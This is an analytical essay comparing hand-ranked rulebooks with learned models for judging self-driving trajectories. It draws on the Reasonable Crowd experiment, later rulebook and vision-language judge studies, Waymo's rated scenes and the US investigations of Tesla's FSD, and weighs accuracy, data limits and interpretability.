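The puddle shows how hard these rules are to write. A strict order that ranks staying out of the oncoming lane above avoiding puddles sends the car through every puddle, and the reverse order sends it into the oncoming lane to avoid a shallow one. A rulebook's author could instead split the lane rule in two, ranking the risk of meeting an oncoming vehicle above the puddle rule and crossing the line on an empty road below it. The risk score would grow when the view is blocked. This handles Elluswamy's two complications, but the car would still cross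 an empty road to avoid any puddle, however shallow. The author would have to add a minimum depth, then presumably something else for ice or a cyclist at the edge of the water.

Elluswamy's case for learning the judgement is also separate from his case for a single network, since Motional's planner learns the judgement and keeps the modules. He argues for a single network because dividing the software into modules loses information, such as how uncertain the car is about what it sees. In his example, the car waited for the last straggler in a line of chickens crossing the road, but in a similar scene it drove around some geese that were standing still. He says the difference lies in subtle cues, such as how the birds move their legs, which nobody would want to program by hand. But those cues help predict what the birds will do, and a rulebook would need the same prediction before it could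 rank the car's options.

The videos show that the network can make sensible choices, but not how often it does. Elluswamy also says that Teslas travel at least twice as far between collisions with FSD engaged as when people drive them manually. This is the company's own figure, and it reflects the combined performance of driver and software, because drivers choose when to engage FSD and are supposed to intervene when it errs. Collision rates alone are also a poor measure of how well the car handles puddles and centre lines.

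### Scale and confidence

Learned models are easier to extend than hand-written priorities. Logistic regression needs one weight per rule, and the algorithm would find all the weights even for 200 rules, whereas a person has to place each rule in a strict order by hand. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their own rulebook would be difficult to extend by hand beyond the simple conditions in their dataset.

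But the data have to contain the situations that matter. Helou's scenarios had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so no algorithm could have learned from them how bad it is to run a red light. People also rarely commit some of the most serious breaches, which leaves few examples to learn from. About 14% of Helou's pairs included a collision, yet in one of them both logistic regression and the random forest rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

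Tesla relies on large amounts of data. According to Elluswamy, its customers' cars can produce 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is uneventful, so the company uses automatic triggers and small networks to pick out the rare cases, such as a car spinning into a barrier, and trains on those. Few competitors could collect as much, but a developer with less data might still do well by choosing it carefully, as Motional did with 80 hours.

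Good data cannot make up for missing inputs. When Kenny and colleagues tested Motional's planner with a cyclist on a closed site, it chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The software that identifies road users had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists. The car's built-in rule-based systems overrode the planner and stopped the car.

Many learned models also output a confidence level. Helou and colleagues compared this confidence with how strongly people agreed about each pair of trajectories. They measured agreement as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total, so a vote of 10 to 4 gives 6/14, or 0.43, and a unanimous vote gives 1. The correlation was 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. This is impressive because the training labels recorded only which trajectory won, not the margin.

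A developer could use a learned model's low confidence to send close cases to human reviewers. A strict order doesn't allow this because its rankings don't show how close a case was. However, the model's confidence can be misleading in unfamiliar situations. In logistic regression, confidence depends only on the difference in cost, so it is near certainty whenever that difference is large, even if nobody has judged a similar pair.

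### Copying unlawful habits

Human drivers often break traffic law, and a model that learns from their driving can learn to do the same. For example, a planner like Motional's rewards trajectories for resembling human driving. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit by 5 km/h, a trajectory that also does so will tend to earn a higher reward than one that keeps to the limit. With a weighted sum, the inferred weight on the speed limit would shrink towards zero. It could even become negative, in which case the model would reward speeding itself.

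The same process produces the behaviour that Elluswamy praises. People steer around puddles and give cyclists extra room even if that means crossing a lane line, and a network can learn this because it is common. Nothing in the recordings distinguishes a sensible exception to a rule from a widespread bad habit.

Developers can reduce the problem by asking people to judge driving instead of recording how they drive. Someone who regularly speeds may still say that a car within the limit is driving more reasonably. This helps less with speeding than with other offences, because viewers have trouble judging speed from a simulation. People may also prefer the unlawful option, and the purpose of asking them about P and Q is to find out whether they do.

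Developers can also select the data. Motional used expert drivers, and Tesla's triggers, which find unusual drives, could in principle discard drives in which the driver runs a red light just as easily. Such a filter requires no priorities, because nobody has to decide whether running a red light is worse than leaving too little clearance. But a crude filter would also discard a drive in which someone edged past a red light to let an ambulance through, which is an example of when breaking the rule is right.

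Further training in simulation is another way to correct habits. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy describes a second network that generates realistic video in response to the car's actions, so the driving network can practise in an artificial world. He suggests using it for reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives a reward for good results, such as driving for a long time without a collision. The reward need not match human behaviour, so it could include a penalty for running red lights. Engineers can also replay an old mistake to check whether a newer version repeats it. Elluswamy presents these as ways to build and test a better driver, and doesn't discuss unlawful habits in the talk.

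These are good replies, but both the filter and the penalty require somebody to define the offence. To filter out drivers who roll through stop signs, a developer has to specify what counts as stopping, which amounts to writing a rule. A penalty in simulation also needs a size, so the developer again has to choose weights. Learning can therefore settle many trade-offs, but developers who want lawful driving still have to write some of the law as explicit rules.

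### The US investigation of Tesla's software

On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD (NHTSA, 2025). It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, which included 14 crashes or fires and resulted in 23 injuries but no deaths. The versions under investigation require an attentive driver, who remains legally responsible for the car.

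Most reports fell into two groups. In one, the car entered an intersection against a red light, and six of these cases ended in a crash. In the other, the car entered an opposing lane during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there.

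NHTSA's opening document does not attribute any of this to habits copied from human drivers. Some complaints allege that the car failed to detect or display the correct traffic signal, which would be a fault in perception rather than judgement. The investigation also concerns how much warning drivers received and whether they had time to intervene.

Complaints had risen from 44 to 62 by 3 December 2025, according to an NHTSA letter to Tesla (2025). NHTSA also counted 14 crash reports filed under a federal reporting order and four media reports. In the letter, it asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD engaged. Without that figure, the complaints can't be converted into a rate and compared with that of human drivers. NHTSA extended the deadline for Tesla's answers to 23 February 2026 (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla has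 argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to take over.

Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported in April that NHTSA and Tesla had held several meetings about the traffic violations. In March, NHTSA had moved a separate FSD investigation, on driving in poor visibility, to the stage that usually precedes a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* covers both investigations into October 2026 and lists no such step for the one on traffic violations. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares*, published on 19 October 2026, still included the reports of running red lights and driving in wrong lanes among the regulatory concerns facing Tesla.

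A newer complaint concerns speeding, a more familiar human habit. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The file lists four incidents and no crashes, and gives no cause for the alleged speeding. NHTSA has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to grant the petition.

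## Which kind of model agrees better with people

Researchers can compare a rulebook with a learned model by asking people which of two trajectories is better, then counting how often each model ranks the pair the same way. Helou and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2021, and Chang and colleagues repeated it in 2026 with a different rulebook. Both tests used simulated drives. Newer studies use recordings from real streets, but they compare learned models with other kinds of hand-written score, not with rulebooks.

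### The Reasonable Crowd experiment

The 92 scenarios have 576 trajectories, about six each. Helou and colleagues built some scenarios by hand and picked the rest from a large number that a traffic simulator generated. A 3D driving simulator then turned the trajectories into videos.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, compared the videos. Each worker needed a good record on the site, more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and a passing score on a test of easy pairs. The 65 workers who took part gave 40,560 answers on the 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

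People often disagreed about which trajectory to choose. In 763 of the pairs (45%), more than nine in ten people chose the same trajectory, but in 180 pairs, at most six in ten chose the more popular one.

Experts ranked the 14 rules as follows.

| Rank | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | No collisions with vulnerable road users |
| 2 | No collisions with vehicles |
| 3 | Stay in the drivable area |
| 4 | Clearance to pedestrians on the road; clearance to pedestrians off the road |
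| 5 | Slow down enough to acknowledge a vulnerable road user in the car's path |
| 6 | Yield to vehicles that have right of way |
| 7 | Stay on the correct side of the road |
| 8 | Clearance to parked cars |
| 9 | Clearance to vehicles on the right; clearance to vehicles on the left |
| 10 | Clearance to the vehicle in front; speed limit; stay in lane |

The two rules in rank 4 are incomparable, as are the two in rank 9. In rank 10, clearance to the vehicle in front is incomparable with each of the other two rules. In the summary on Motional's website, Helou and colleagues describe the rulebook as hand-crafted independently of the dataset. Unlike the learned models, it was therefore not fitted to people's answers.

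This rulebook compares the highest-ranked rule that each trajectory breaks. It does not rank the trajectories when those two rules are incomparable or when neither trajectory breaks any rule.

The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, or 7% of the total. Most of them involved clearance on the left against clearance on the right, and people sometimes had a preference where the experts had been indifferent. In one such pair, 11 of 14 people chose the same trajectory. Helou and colleagues passed the undecided pairs to a decision tree, at most four levels deep, which they had trained on the data. The combined model therefore uses the rulebook for 93% of the pairs and a learned model for the rest.

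### Turning votes into labels

Helou and colleagues used scores from a Bradley–Terry model, instead of a simple majority vote, to decide which trajectory in each pair got the label. In this model, a standard way of ranking items from pairwise contests, each trajectory has a positive score s, and people prefer x to y with probability s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)). An algorithm finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, and the label goes to the trajectory with the higher score.

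In one entry that Chang and colleagues reproduce from the dataset, eight people preferred trajectory a to trajectory b and two preferred b. On those votes alone, a's score would be four times b's, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, the share of people who preferred a. But the model also accounts for how a and b did against other trajectories in the scenario.

In an invented example, trajectory a beats b by 9 votes to 1, b beats c by 9 to 1, and c beats a by 6 to 4. In total, a has 13 votes, b has 10 and c has 7. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry scores rank trajectories by their total votes, so a ranks above c even though most people who compared the two chose c.

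Pooling the votes like this reduces noise and removes cycles of preference, which neither a rulebook nor a weighted sum could reproduce. But the label for a close pair can contradict the direct vote. And because the labels ignore the margin, disagreeing with a 13–11 vote lowers a model's score as much as disagreeing with a unanimous one.

Helou and colleagues tested the learned models on scenarios that the models had not trained on. They divided the scenarios into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until each group had served as the test set. Splitting by pair instead would have put the same trajectory in both the training and the test data, and a model could have done well by remembering which trajectories people liked. They also split each training set into ten parts to choose settings such as tree depth, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

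### Accuracy in 2021

The table gives the percentage of labels that each model matched. A coin toss would score 50%. The last column gives the percentage of annotators who matched the labels more often than the model did on the pairs they had judged.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Annotators who did better (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3 ± 2.4 | 61.4 ± 11.2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1 ± 2.5 | 70.5 ± 7.4 |
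| Rulebook, with a decision tree for undecided pairs | 78.4 ± 2.8 | 75.8 ± 8.3 |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4 ± 3.5 | 76.5 ± 8.5 |

The rulebook alone matched 78.9% of the labels on the 1,564 pairs it could rank. The combined score of 78.4% in the table implies that the decision tree got roughly 72% of the other 118 right. Random guessing on those pairs would have given a combined score of about 77%, so the decision tree adds little.

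Most of these differences are too small to show which model agrees better with people. Logistic regression leads the rulebook by 0.7 points, but each figure has an uncertainty of more than 2 points. The rulebook's 2-point lead over the decision tree is no more convincing. The random forest's 3.9-point lead over the rulebook is stronger evidence of a difference, although their uncertainty ranges still overlap.

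The uncertainty is large because the dataset's 1,682 pairs come from only 92 scenarios, and the pairs within a scenario reuse the same few trajectories. Comparing two models split by split would be more sensitive than comparing their ranges, but Helou and colleagues don't report a split-by-split comparison.

The comparison is clearer when we separate the pairs by how much people agreed. The first column below gives the share of people who chose the more popular trajectory, which we converted from the paper's agreement measure.

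| Share choosing the more popular trajectory | Pairs | Random forest (%) | Logistic regression (%) | Rulebook with tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 60.9 ± 6.6 | 54.3 ± 8.2 | 57.4 ± 5.9 |
| 60–70% | 146 | 65.2 ± 8.7 | 65.3 ± 9.5 | 66.2 ± 7.1 |
| 70–80% | 325 | 75.7 ± 3.9 | 70.6 ± 5.3 | 72.4 ± 4.5 |
| 80–90% | 268 | 82.7 ± 4.8 | 80.8 ± 5.4 | 75.4 ± 5.7 |
| Over 90% | 763 | 93.3 ± 1.9 | 90.4 ± 3.0 | 86.8 ± 3.4 |

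All three models do badly on close pairs, where the differences between them are not meaningful. On the pairs where people agree most, the random forest does better than the other two. In the bottom row, its range no longer overlaps with the rulebook's, and it makes about 51 mistakes compared with the rulebook's 101. These mistakes matter more than those on close pairs, because a model that contradicts more than 90% of the judges has probably missed something, while going against a 13–11 vote is hardly an error.

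Some of the rulebook's mistakes come from the rules, not from their order. In one pair of trajectories, the car either changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians beside the road or stayed in its lane and passed somewhat closer. The rulebook ranked the lane change higher, but all 14 people preferred staying in the lane, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the required clearance might be too large. They also found that no rule covered comfort or giving way at pedestrian crossings. However, the random forest used the same rules and made half as many mistakes on the clearest pairs. The way the rulebook combines the scores must therefore be part of the problem too, as in the pair resembling P and Q, where its ranking contradicted everyone's choice.

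Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which helps the learned models here. In one pair, both the random forest and logistic regression picked the option that hit the pedestrian. This lowered their accuracy no more than a wrong answer about clearance to a parked car, though a regulator would surely give it more weight.

### A new rulebook on the same data

Chang and colleagues tested their grouped rulebook on the same pairs, labelled in the same way. They left out the rules on progress and comfort because of dataset limitations, so the test covered 15 of their 19 rules, in five groups that kept the default order.

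| Version of the rulebook | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Default order | 80.9 ± 1.8 |
| Default order, tuned thresholds | 81.8 ± 2.0 |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping neighbouring groups only | 85.08 |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping any two groups | 85.97 |

The default version scores between logistic regression and the random forest, and its uncertainty range overlaps with both. It scores 2.5 points higher than the 2021 rulebook, but that difference is also within the uncertainty. These results suggest that a carefully written rulebook can agree with people about as well as the simpler learned models on this data.

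Chang and colleagues say that they designed their rulebook independently of the dataset. This independence is weaker than in 2021, when the experts had no access to the data. By 2026 the data had been public for years, along with an account of where the first rulebook went wrong, and Wongpiromsarn had worked on both papers. Knowing about the earlier mistakes could have helped the designers avoid them without fitting the new rulebook to the data. Small design choices also matter at this scale, since redefining a single rule changed the accuracy by up to two points.

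The tuned version adjusts the numbers inside the rules, such as the distance that counts as too close. The algorithm works down the rulebook from the top, because a higher rule decides more of the comparisons. For each rule, it tries a list of candidate values and keeps the one that gives the best agreement with people. Chang and colleagues used the same five-way split and ten repetitions as the 2021 experiment, so this result can be compared with the earlier ones. The gain of 0.9 points is too small to count as an improvement.

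### A separate order for each scenario

The two highest figures come from a different kind of test. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the best order of the other four groups, separately for each scenario. Those four groups can be ordered in 24 ways. In each round, their swapping method tries all six possible swaps and keeps the one that adds the most matching labels.

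This search is greedy, meaning that it always takes the best immediate step, so it can get stuck at an order that no single swap improves even though a better one exists. Here it converged within two rounds and did as well as trying every order. The cautious version, which allows only the three swaps between neighbours, scored less than a point lower.

These figures of 85 to 86% can't be compared with the others, because the search appears to have been scored on the same labels it was fitted to. The procedure in the appendix takes a set of labelled pairs and returns the order that best matches them. Chang and colleagues describe held-out pairs for the tuned thresholds but not for this test. The result therefore measures how well 92 separately fitted orders describe answers people have already given.

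Luck alone could produce much of the gain. A scenario has about 18 pairs on average. Suppose two orders are equally good in general but disagree on 4 of the 18, and each is equally likely to be right on any of the four. Each order would get 2 of them right on average, but the one that did better on these pairs would get 2.75 right on average. The extra 0.75 raises the accuracy by about 4 points, and the whole improvement over the default order was 5 points. The actual search chose among 24 orders instead of two, so luck could have added even more.

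People's priorities may still depend on the situation, and the example of the pedestrians who approach the car makes this plausible. But when a car enters a new scenario, there are no votes on that scenario to fit an order to. A more useful test would fit one order for each type of situation, such as a busy intersection, and score it on scenarios of that type that were not used to fit it.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences among the annotators. They argue that no rulebook could match every label, because the median annotator in the 2021 data matched only 84.1% of them. This is true of close pairs, where the label is nearly random. But a model can still exceed 84.1%, because that figure measures how well one person predicts the crowd, and a model doesn't have to share that person's quirks. Human variation also can't explain why the 2021 rulebook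 got 13% of the clearest pairs wrong. We don't know whether the new rulebook does better on those pairs, because the 2026 results aren't broken down by how strongly annotators agreed.

### Limits of the simulated drives

Both tests use the same small, artificial world. It has two maps, an urban area with four-way intersections and a small suburb. The weather is always sunny, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists. Fourteen rules are enough for such a place, so the results are weak evidence about a rulebook that ranks 200.

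The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so some people may have mistaken a crash for a near miss. Such errors would particularly affect the labels for the highest-ranked rules. The other road users follow fixed courses, so they never brake for a car that cuts in. The judges therefore saw either a crash or a clean pass, but never the disruption that makes cutting in unreasonable on a real road.

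Proponents of rulebooks ran both comparisons, and most of the 2021 team worked at Motional. Bias is not much of a concern in the 2021 paper, because the experts fixed the order of the rules before seeing the data, a learned model did best, and anyone can download the dataset and check. The 2026 result deserves more caution, since a lead of a point or two could come from choices in defining the rules.

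The comparison is also biased against the learned models, which trained on about 74 scenarios at a time and saw only the differences between violation scores. More data and a fuller view of the scene might well improve them, but would not change a fixed rulebook. Helou and colleagues suggested comparing rule-based models with ones trained on richer descriptions of the scene.

### Human judgements of real streets

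Recent work on richer scenes mostly takes aim at one hand-written measure, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). It belongs to NAVSIM, a public benchmark that replays recordings of real driving and scores the trajectory that a planner proposes for the next four seconds. EPDMS multiplies two parts:

- The product of four scores, for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights. A zero on any of them makes the total zero.
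- A weighted average of scores for time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort.

The four multiplied scores in EPDMS work rather like top-ranked rules, but the rest is a weighted sum, so EPDMS is not a rulebook. Some parts of the sum are also crude. Lane keeping, for instance, scores 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, and 1 otherwise.

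*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained human drivers lost points on this measure. They averaged only 0.87 each for lane keeping and progress on NAVSIM's test recordings, often because they had moved over for a stopped vehicle or slowed down out of caution. The researchers collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories from such scenes, each pairing the human driver's trajectory with an alternative from a fixed collection. In some pairs, one trajectory keeps to its lane and the other makes better progress, while in the rest only progress differs.

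One of the researchers labelled the 1,166 test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous to judge. Nobody checked whether a second person would agree with the labels, which Song and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The 2021 experiment, by contrast, collected 24 answers per pair.

Their model, also called DriveCritic, is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input. It receives camera images, a map with the two trajectories drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS scores for lane keeping and progress. It then reasons in words and picks the better trajectory. Most of its training labels did not come from human judges. For the lane-keeping pairs, the researchers assumed that the human driver's trajectory was better, and for the others they used GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to choose.

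*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, tested another model on 862 of the same pairs. The table compares the two sets of results. The last row is a baseline that always picks the human driver's trajectory. The first figure in that row comes from the vote counts that Song and colleagues give. The second is the score of a distance measure that Sun and colleagues tested, which is equivalent to the baseline because it rewards closeness to the human trajectory.

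| Judge | Accuracy on 1,166 pairs (%) | Accuracy on 862 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5, without further training | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| DriveCritic | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| DriveJudge | not tested | 82.8 |
| Always the human driver's trajectory | 78.2 | 70.5 |

Learned models clearly beat EPDMS on this test, but Song and colleagues deliberately picked scenes where EPDMS tends to go wrong, so its score of 41.4% doesn't show how well it does on ordinary driving. DriveCritic also did slightly worse on the full test than the simple baseline. The baseline has the advantage of using information about which trajectory the human drove, but its score shows how lopsided the answers are. When the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories, DriveCritic changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs, which can't happen with a rulebook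 or a weighted sum.

To make the smaller test, Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs that they considered ambiguous. This is exactly the number of progress-only pairs in which the original annotator preferred the human driver's slower trajectory. The 70.5% in the last row is consistent with the removal of those pairs, since it equals 608 pairs, the number of lane-keeping pairs in which the annotator preferred the human's trajectory. If those were the pairs removed, the remaining test has no progress-only case where caution was the better choice. That would also explain why EPDMS, which rewards progress, improved so much.

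Neither paper tested a rulebook, but the lane-keeping pairs suggest how one would have performed. In some of these pairs the human left the centre of the lane to keep moving, and in others the human stayed in the lane and went slower. The annotator sided with the human in 92% of them, so two pairs can have nearly the same scores and opposite answers. Any fixed order of lane keeping and progress would get many of these pairs wrong, and so would fixed weights. The right answer depends on context, such as a stopped vehicle ahead. A rule about clearance might capture some of that context, so EPDMS fails partly because it lacks the right rules.

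DriveJudge keeps the hand-written rules and learns when to apply them. For each scene, a vision-language model marks each of seven EPDMS rules as useful or questionable, and the program averages the scores of the useful ones with their usual weights. If a car has perfect scores on two rules and zero on lane keeping, and all three have equal weight, it gets 0.67. If the model marks lane keeping as questionable because the car is in front of a construction site, the car gets 1.

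For their main test, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second windows of human driving that had scored badly on the EPDMS rules. Annotators decided whether the driving was reasonable in context and rejected 15% of the windows. On a test set of 1,083 windows, the researchers measured how often each judge scored a randomly chosen reasonable window higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Random guessing would achieve 50%.

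| Judge | Chance of ranking the reasonable window higher (%) |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7 |
| Image classifier trained on the labels | 58.4 |
| Vision-language model giving its own score, trained on the labels | 68.7 |
| DriveJudge, small version | 78.0 |
| DriveJudge, large version | 78.9 |

The two middle rows are informative because those models learned from the same people without the hand-written rules. The vision-language model gained 9 points when it chose among rules instead of giving its own score. Sun and colleagues say this is because the model judges distance poorly, while the rules measure it exactly. EPDMS was again at a disadvantage because the researchers had selected driving that it scored badly.

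How well a model agrees with people also depends heavily on whose judgements it trains on. After training on the reasonable/unreasonable labels, the small version of DriveJudge chose the preferred trajectory in only 58.8% of the 862 pairs, about as often as EPDMS. Further training on pairs from the DriveCritic dataset raised this to 80.6%, so much of its success on that test comes from learning the preferences in that dataset.

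*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, presents 4,021 recordings of rare situations, including construction zones, cyclists losing control and animals on the road. These fill many of the gaps in the 2021 dataset. For each rated scene, trained raters found the moment when the car had to make a decision, picked three possible trajectories for the next five seconds and scored each from 0 to 10. At least one had to be good.

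A planner scores well when its planned trajectory is close to one that the raters liked. At three and five seconds into the plan, it receives the full rating of any rated trajectory that is close enough. At higher speeds, the limits are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five. Beyond these limits, the rating falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the allowed distance. The final score is the average of the best results at the two times, with a minimum of 4.

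Suppose a plan runs 1.5 metres to the left of a trajectory rated 10 and is far from the other two rated trajectories. At three seconds, it is 1.5 times the allowed distance away, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At five seconds, it is within the allowed distance, so it scores the full 10. The average is 6.6.

The planners that Xu and colleagues describe received ratings between about 7.5 and 8.0. Across 19 entries, staying closer to the recorded drive was only weakly associated with higher ratings, and one of the most accurate imitators had one of the lower ratings. The best-rated planner, Poutine, was trained with the raters' score as its reward and scored 7.99. A similar planner, AutoVLA, was trained to stay close to the recorded drive and scored 7.56. The two also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The result still supports the idea that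 a model can learn things from people's judgments of driving that it doesn't learn by copying how they drive.

Xu and colleagues did not test a rulebook either, and their ratings would not be a neutral test of one, because the raters' instructions are a weighted sum. Raters started from 10 points and deducted 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 each for unnecessary braking and poor efficiency. A trajectory with one safety problem therefore scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and wastes time, unless the rater uses the discretion to deduct more for combined faults. A rulebook with safety as the top priority would rank the safe trajectory higher, but this would not improve its agreement with the ratings.

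## What can be inspected in each kind of model

Helou and colleagues call their rulebook "by far the most interpretable" of the models they compared. But interpretability covers several abilities, and a model can offer one without another. Four questions separate them:

- Can a reader explain a verdict after the model has given it?
- Can a reader predict a verdict without running the model?
- Can anyone prove that the model will never give a certain verdict?
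- Can an engineer change one verdict without disturbing others?

A crash investigator needs explanations, a safety driver needs to predict the car, a regulator wants guarantees, and the engineers who maintain the model have to correct it. The table shows how much each would have to read.

| Model | What there is to read |
|---|---|
| Rulebook | 14 rules in ten ranks |
| Small decision tree | At most 15 yes/no questions, if the tree has four levels |
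| Logistic regression | 14 weights |
| Random forest | Every question in every tree |
| Network that judges from the scene | A very large number of weights with no individual meaning |

The rulebook, the tree, logistic regression and the forest all depend on the formulas behind the 14 violation scores. Any advantage the rulebook has over the other three therefore comes from its priority order. The neural network that Helou and colleagues tested also took those scores as input, so it did not judge directly from the scene.

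### Explaining one verdict

One of Helou's pairs compares a trajectory that hits a pedestrian with one that hits a vehicle. The rulebook ranks the one that hits the vehicle higher, and the reason can be stated in one line: only the other trajectory breaks the highest rule, which covers collisions with vulnerable road users. Of the 34 people who judged the pair, 29 agreed with this ranking.

The rulebook ranks P above Q because Q crosses onto the wrong side of the road and P doesn't. This reason is short, but it may be a bad one, since everyone who judged the similar pair in the dataset disagreed. Even so, a critic can see immediately which priority to dispute.

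A small decision tree's judgement can also be explained completely by listing the comparisons that led to it and their results. A tree with four levels needs at most four comparisons. They can look arbitrary, because the training algorithm chose each comparison and cut-off by how well it separated the training pairs. If the tree tests whether one trajectory's clearance score is more than 0.5 worse than the other's, the only justification for using 0.5 rather than 0.4 is that it fitted the data better.

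Logistic regression explains a judgement as a sum of weighted penalties, one for each rule. With the invented weights of 6 and 3, P's penalty of 2.4 comes entirely from clearance and Q's penalty of 0.3 from the side rule. An engineer can therefore report which rule decided the comparison and by how much, which is more than the rulebook offers. The explanation is less satisfying when two trajectories differ on ten rules and several small terms together decide the result, because no single rule explains it.

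A random forest with 100 trees might rank one trajectory above another by 57 votes to 43. Each of those 57 trees reached its vote by its own path, and the paths may rely on different rules. An engineer can change one score at a time to see which changes flip the vote, but this only shows how the forest behaves near that one case.

A network that judges from the scene has no rules to inspect, so researchers have to build the explanation in. In Motional's planner, Kenny and colleagues replaced the layer that computed the reward with one that estimates the probability of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer uses only those probabilities, so the concepts on the car's display are the ones that determined the planner's choice. This changed the planner's driving results in simulation by less than 1%.

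In tests away from public roads, the car kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off area. The safety driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and the car moved off once the driver steered it away from some parked vehicles. At another spot, the car stopped next to a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The car stopped there again after the team removed the cone, so the cone wasn't the cause.

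These explanations show that the network behaved as if a stopped vehicle were ahead, but not why it made that mistake on an empty stretch of road. The concept layer is also unreliable. On data it hadn't trained on, it detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct.

### Predicting a verdict

Predicting a model's choice is harder than explaining it because the reader doesn't yet know which rule will matter. Given the violation scores, anyone can apply a strict order by going down the list until the two trajectories differ. A small tree takes at most four comparisons. Logistic regression takes up to 14 multiplications and a sum, which is easy with a calculator, but a person working by eye could only guess at the close cases. The practical way to predict the choice of a forest or a network is to run it.

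Passengers and police officers, however, see the road and not the scores. They can tell that a car is about to hit a pedestrian, so they can predict the rulebook's verdict on the collision pair, but they can't tell whether a gap of 1.2 metres to the next car breaks a clearance rule unless they know its threshold. This difficulty is common, because Helou's drives broke the rules on clearance to vehicles and lane keeping most often.

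Explanations can also help people predict how a network will behave. When Kenny and colleagues tested Motional's car with a cyclist, the car stopped every time, but the display showed a probability below 1% for "close to cyclist". The driver noticed and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. This caution was justified because only the car's built-in rules were preventing a collision.

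Kenny and colleagues then showed simulated versions of these events to 120 people online. One group saw the network's explanations and a control group saw generic ones. Participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken idea of what the car was doing. The average rating was 3.37 with the network's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones. This is good evidence that the network's explanations correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that they help people predict the car's behaviour, because nobody had to say what the car would do next.

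### Proving that a verdict never occurs

The rulebook is strongest on guarantees. Its highest-priority rule ranks any trajectory that avoids hitting a pedestrian above any that hits one. The proof takes one step and covers every scenario, including untested ones, but it assumes that the rule gives every such collision a violation score above zero.

Logistic regression and the random forest have no such guarantee, and both rated the trajectory that hit the pedestrian as the better one in Helou's pair. With logistic regression, this can happen even when the weights look sensible. Suppose the weight is 5 for hitting a pedestrian and 4 for hitting a vehicle, and each is multiplied by a score that grows with the severity of the impact. If the pedestrian collision scores 0.2 and the vehicle collision scores 0.5, the weighted penalties are 1 and 2, so the model rates hitting the pedestrian as better.

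This can be ruled out only if the weight on pedestrian collisions, multiplied by the smallest possible collision score, exceeds the largest weighted total that all the other rules could add up to. If the smallest score is 0.01 and the other rules can add up to 10, the weight has to be above 1,000. Nothing in the training pushes the weight that high, because the algorithm only lowers the total penalty over all the training pairs, and a mistake on a collision pair counts no more than an equally confident mistake about lane keeping. Helou and colleagues also penalised large weights, which makes a weight that large less likely.

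Correlation between rules can weaken the collision rule's weight further. A car that hits a pedestrian has also come too close to one, so logistic regression can give the clearance rule some of the weight that should go to the collision rule. Helou and colleagues say that some correlation between those rules is unavoidable. They don't say which of these effects produced the error in their pair.

About 14% of the pairs, or roughly 235, contained a collision, so a shortage of collisions is not an obvious explanation. But a pair that compares a collision with a clean pass only trains a model to treat collisions as bad. To learn which collision is worse, the model needs pairs that compare different kinds of collision, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

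Helou and colleagues acknowledge that they could have trained the models differently, for example by giving more weight to the pairs with collisions. If each of those pairs counted ten times, the models would probably make fewer mistakes on them. This would have been a fairer test of what learning can do, but it still wouldn't have proved anything about a pair outside the training data. They also leave open how best to build the views of experts and regulators into a learned model.

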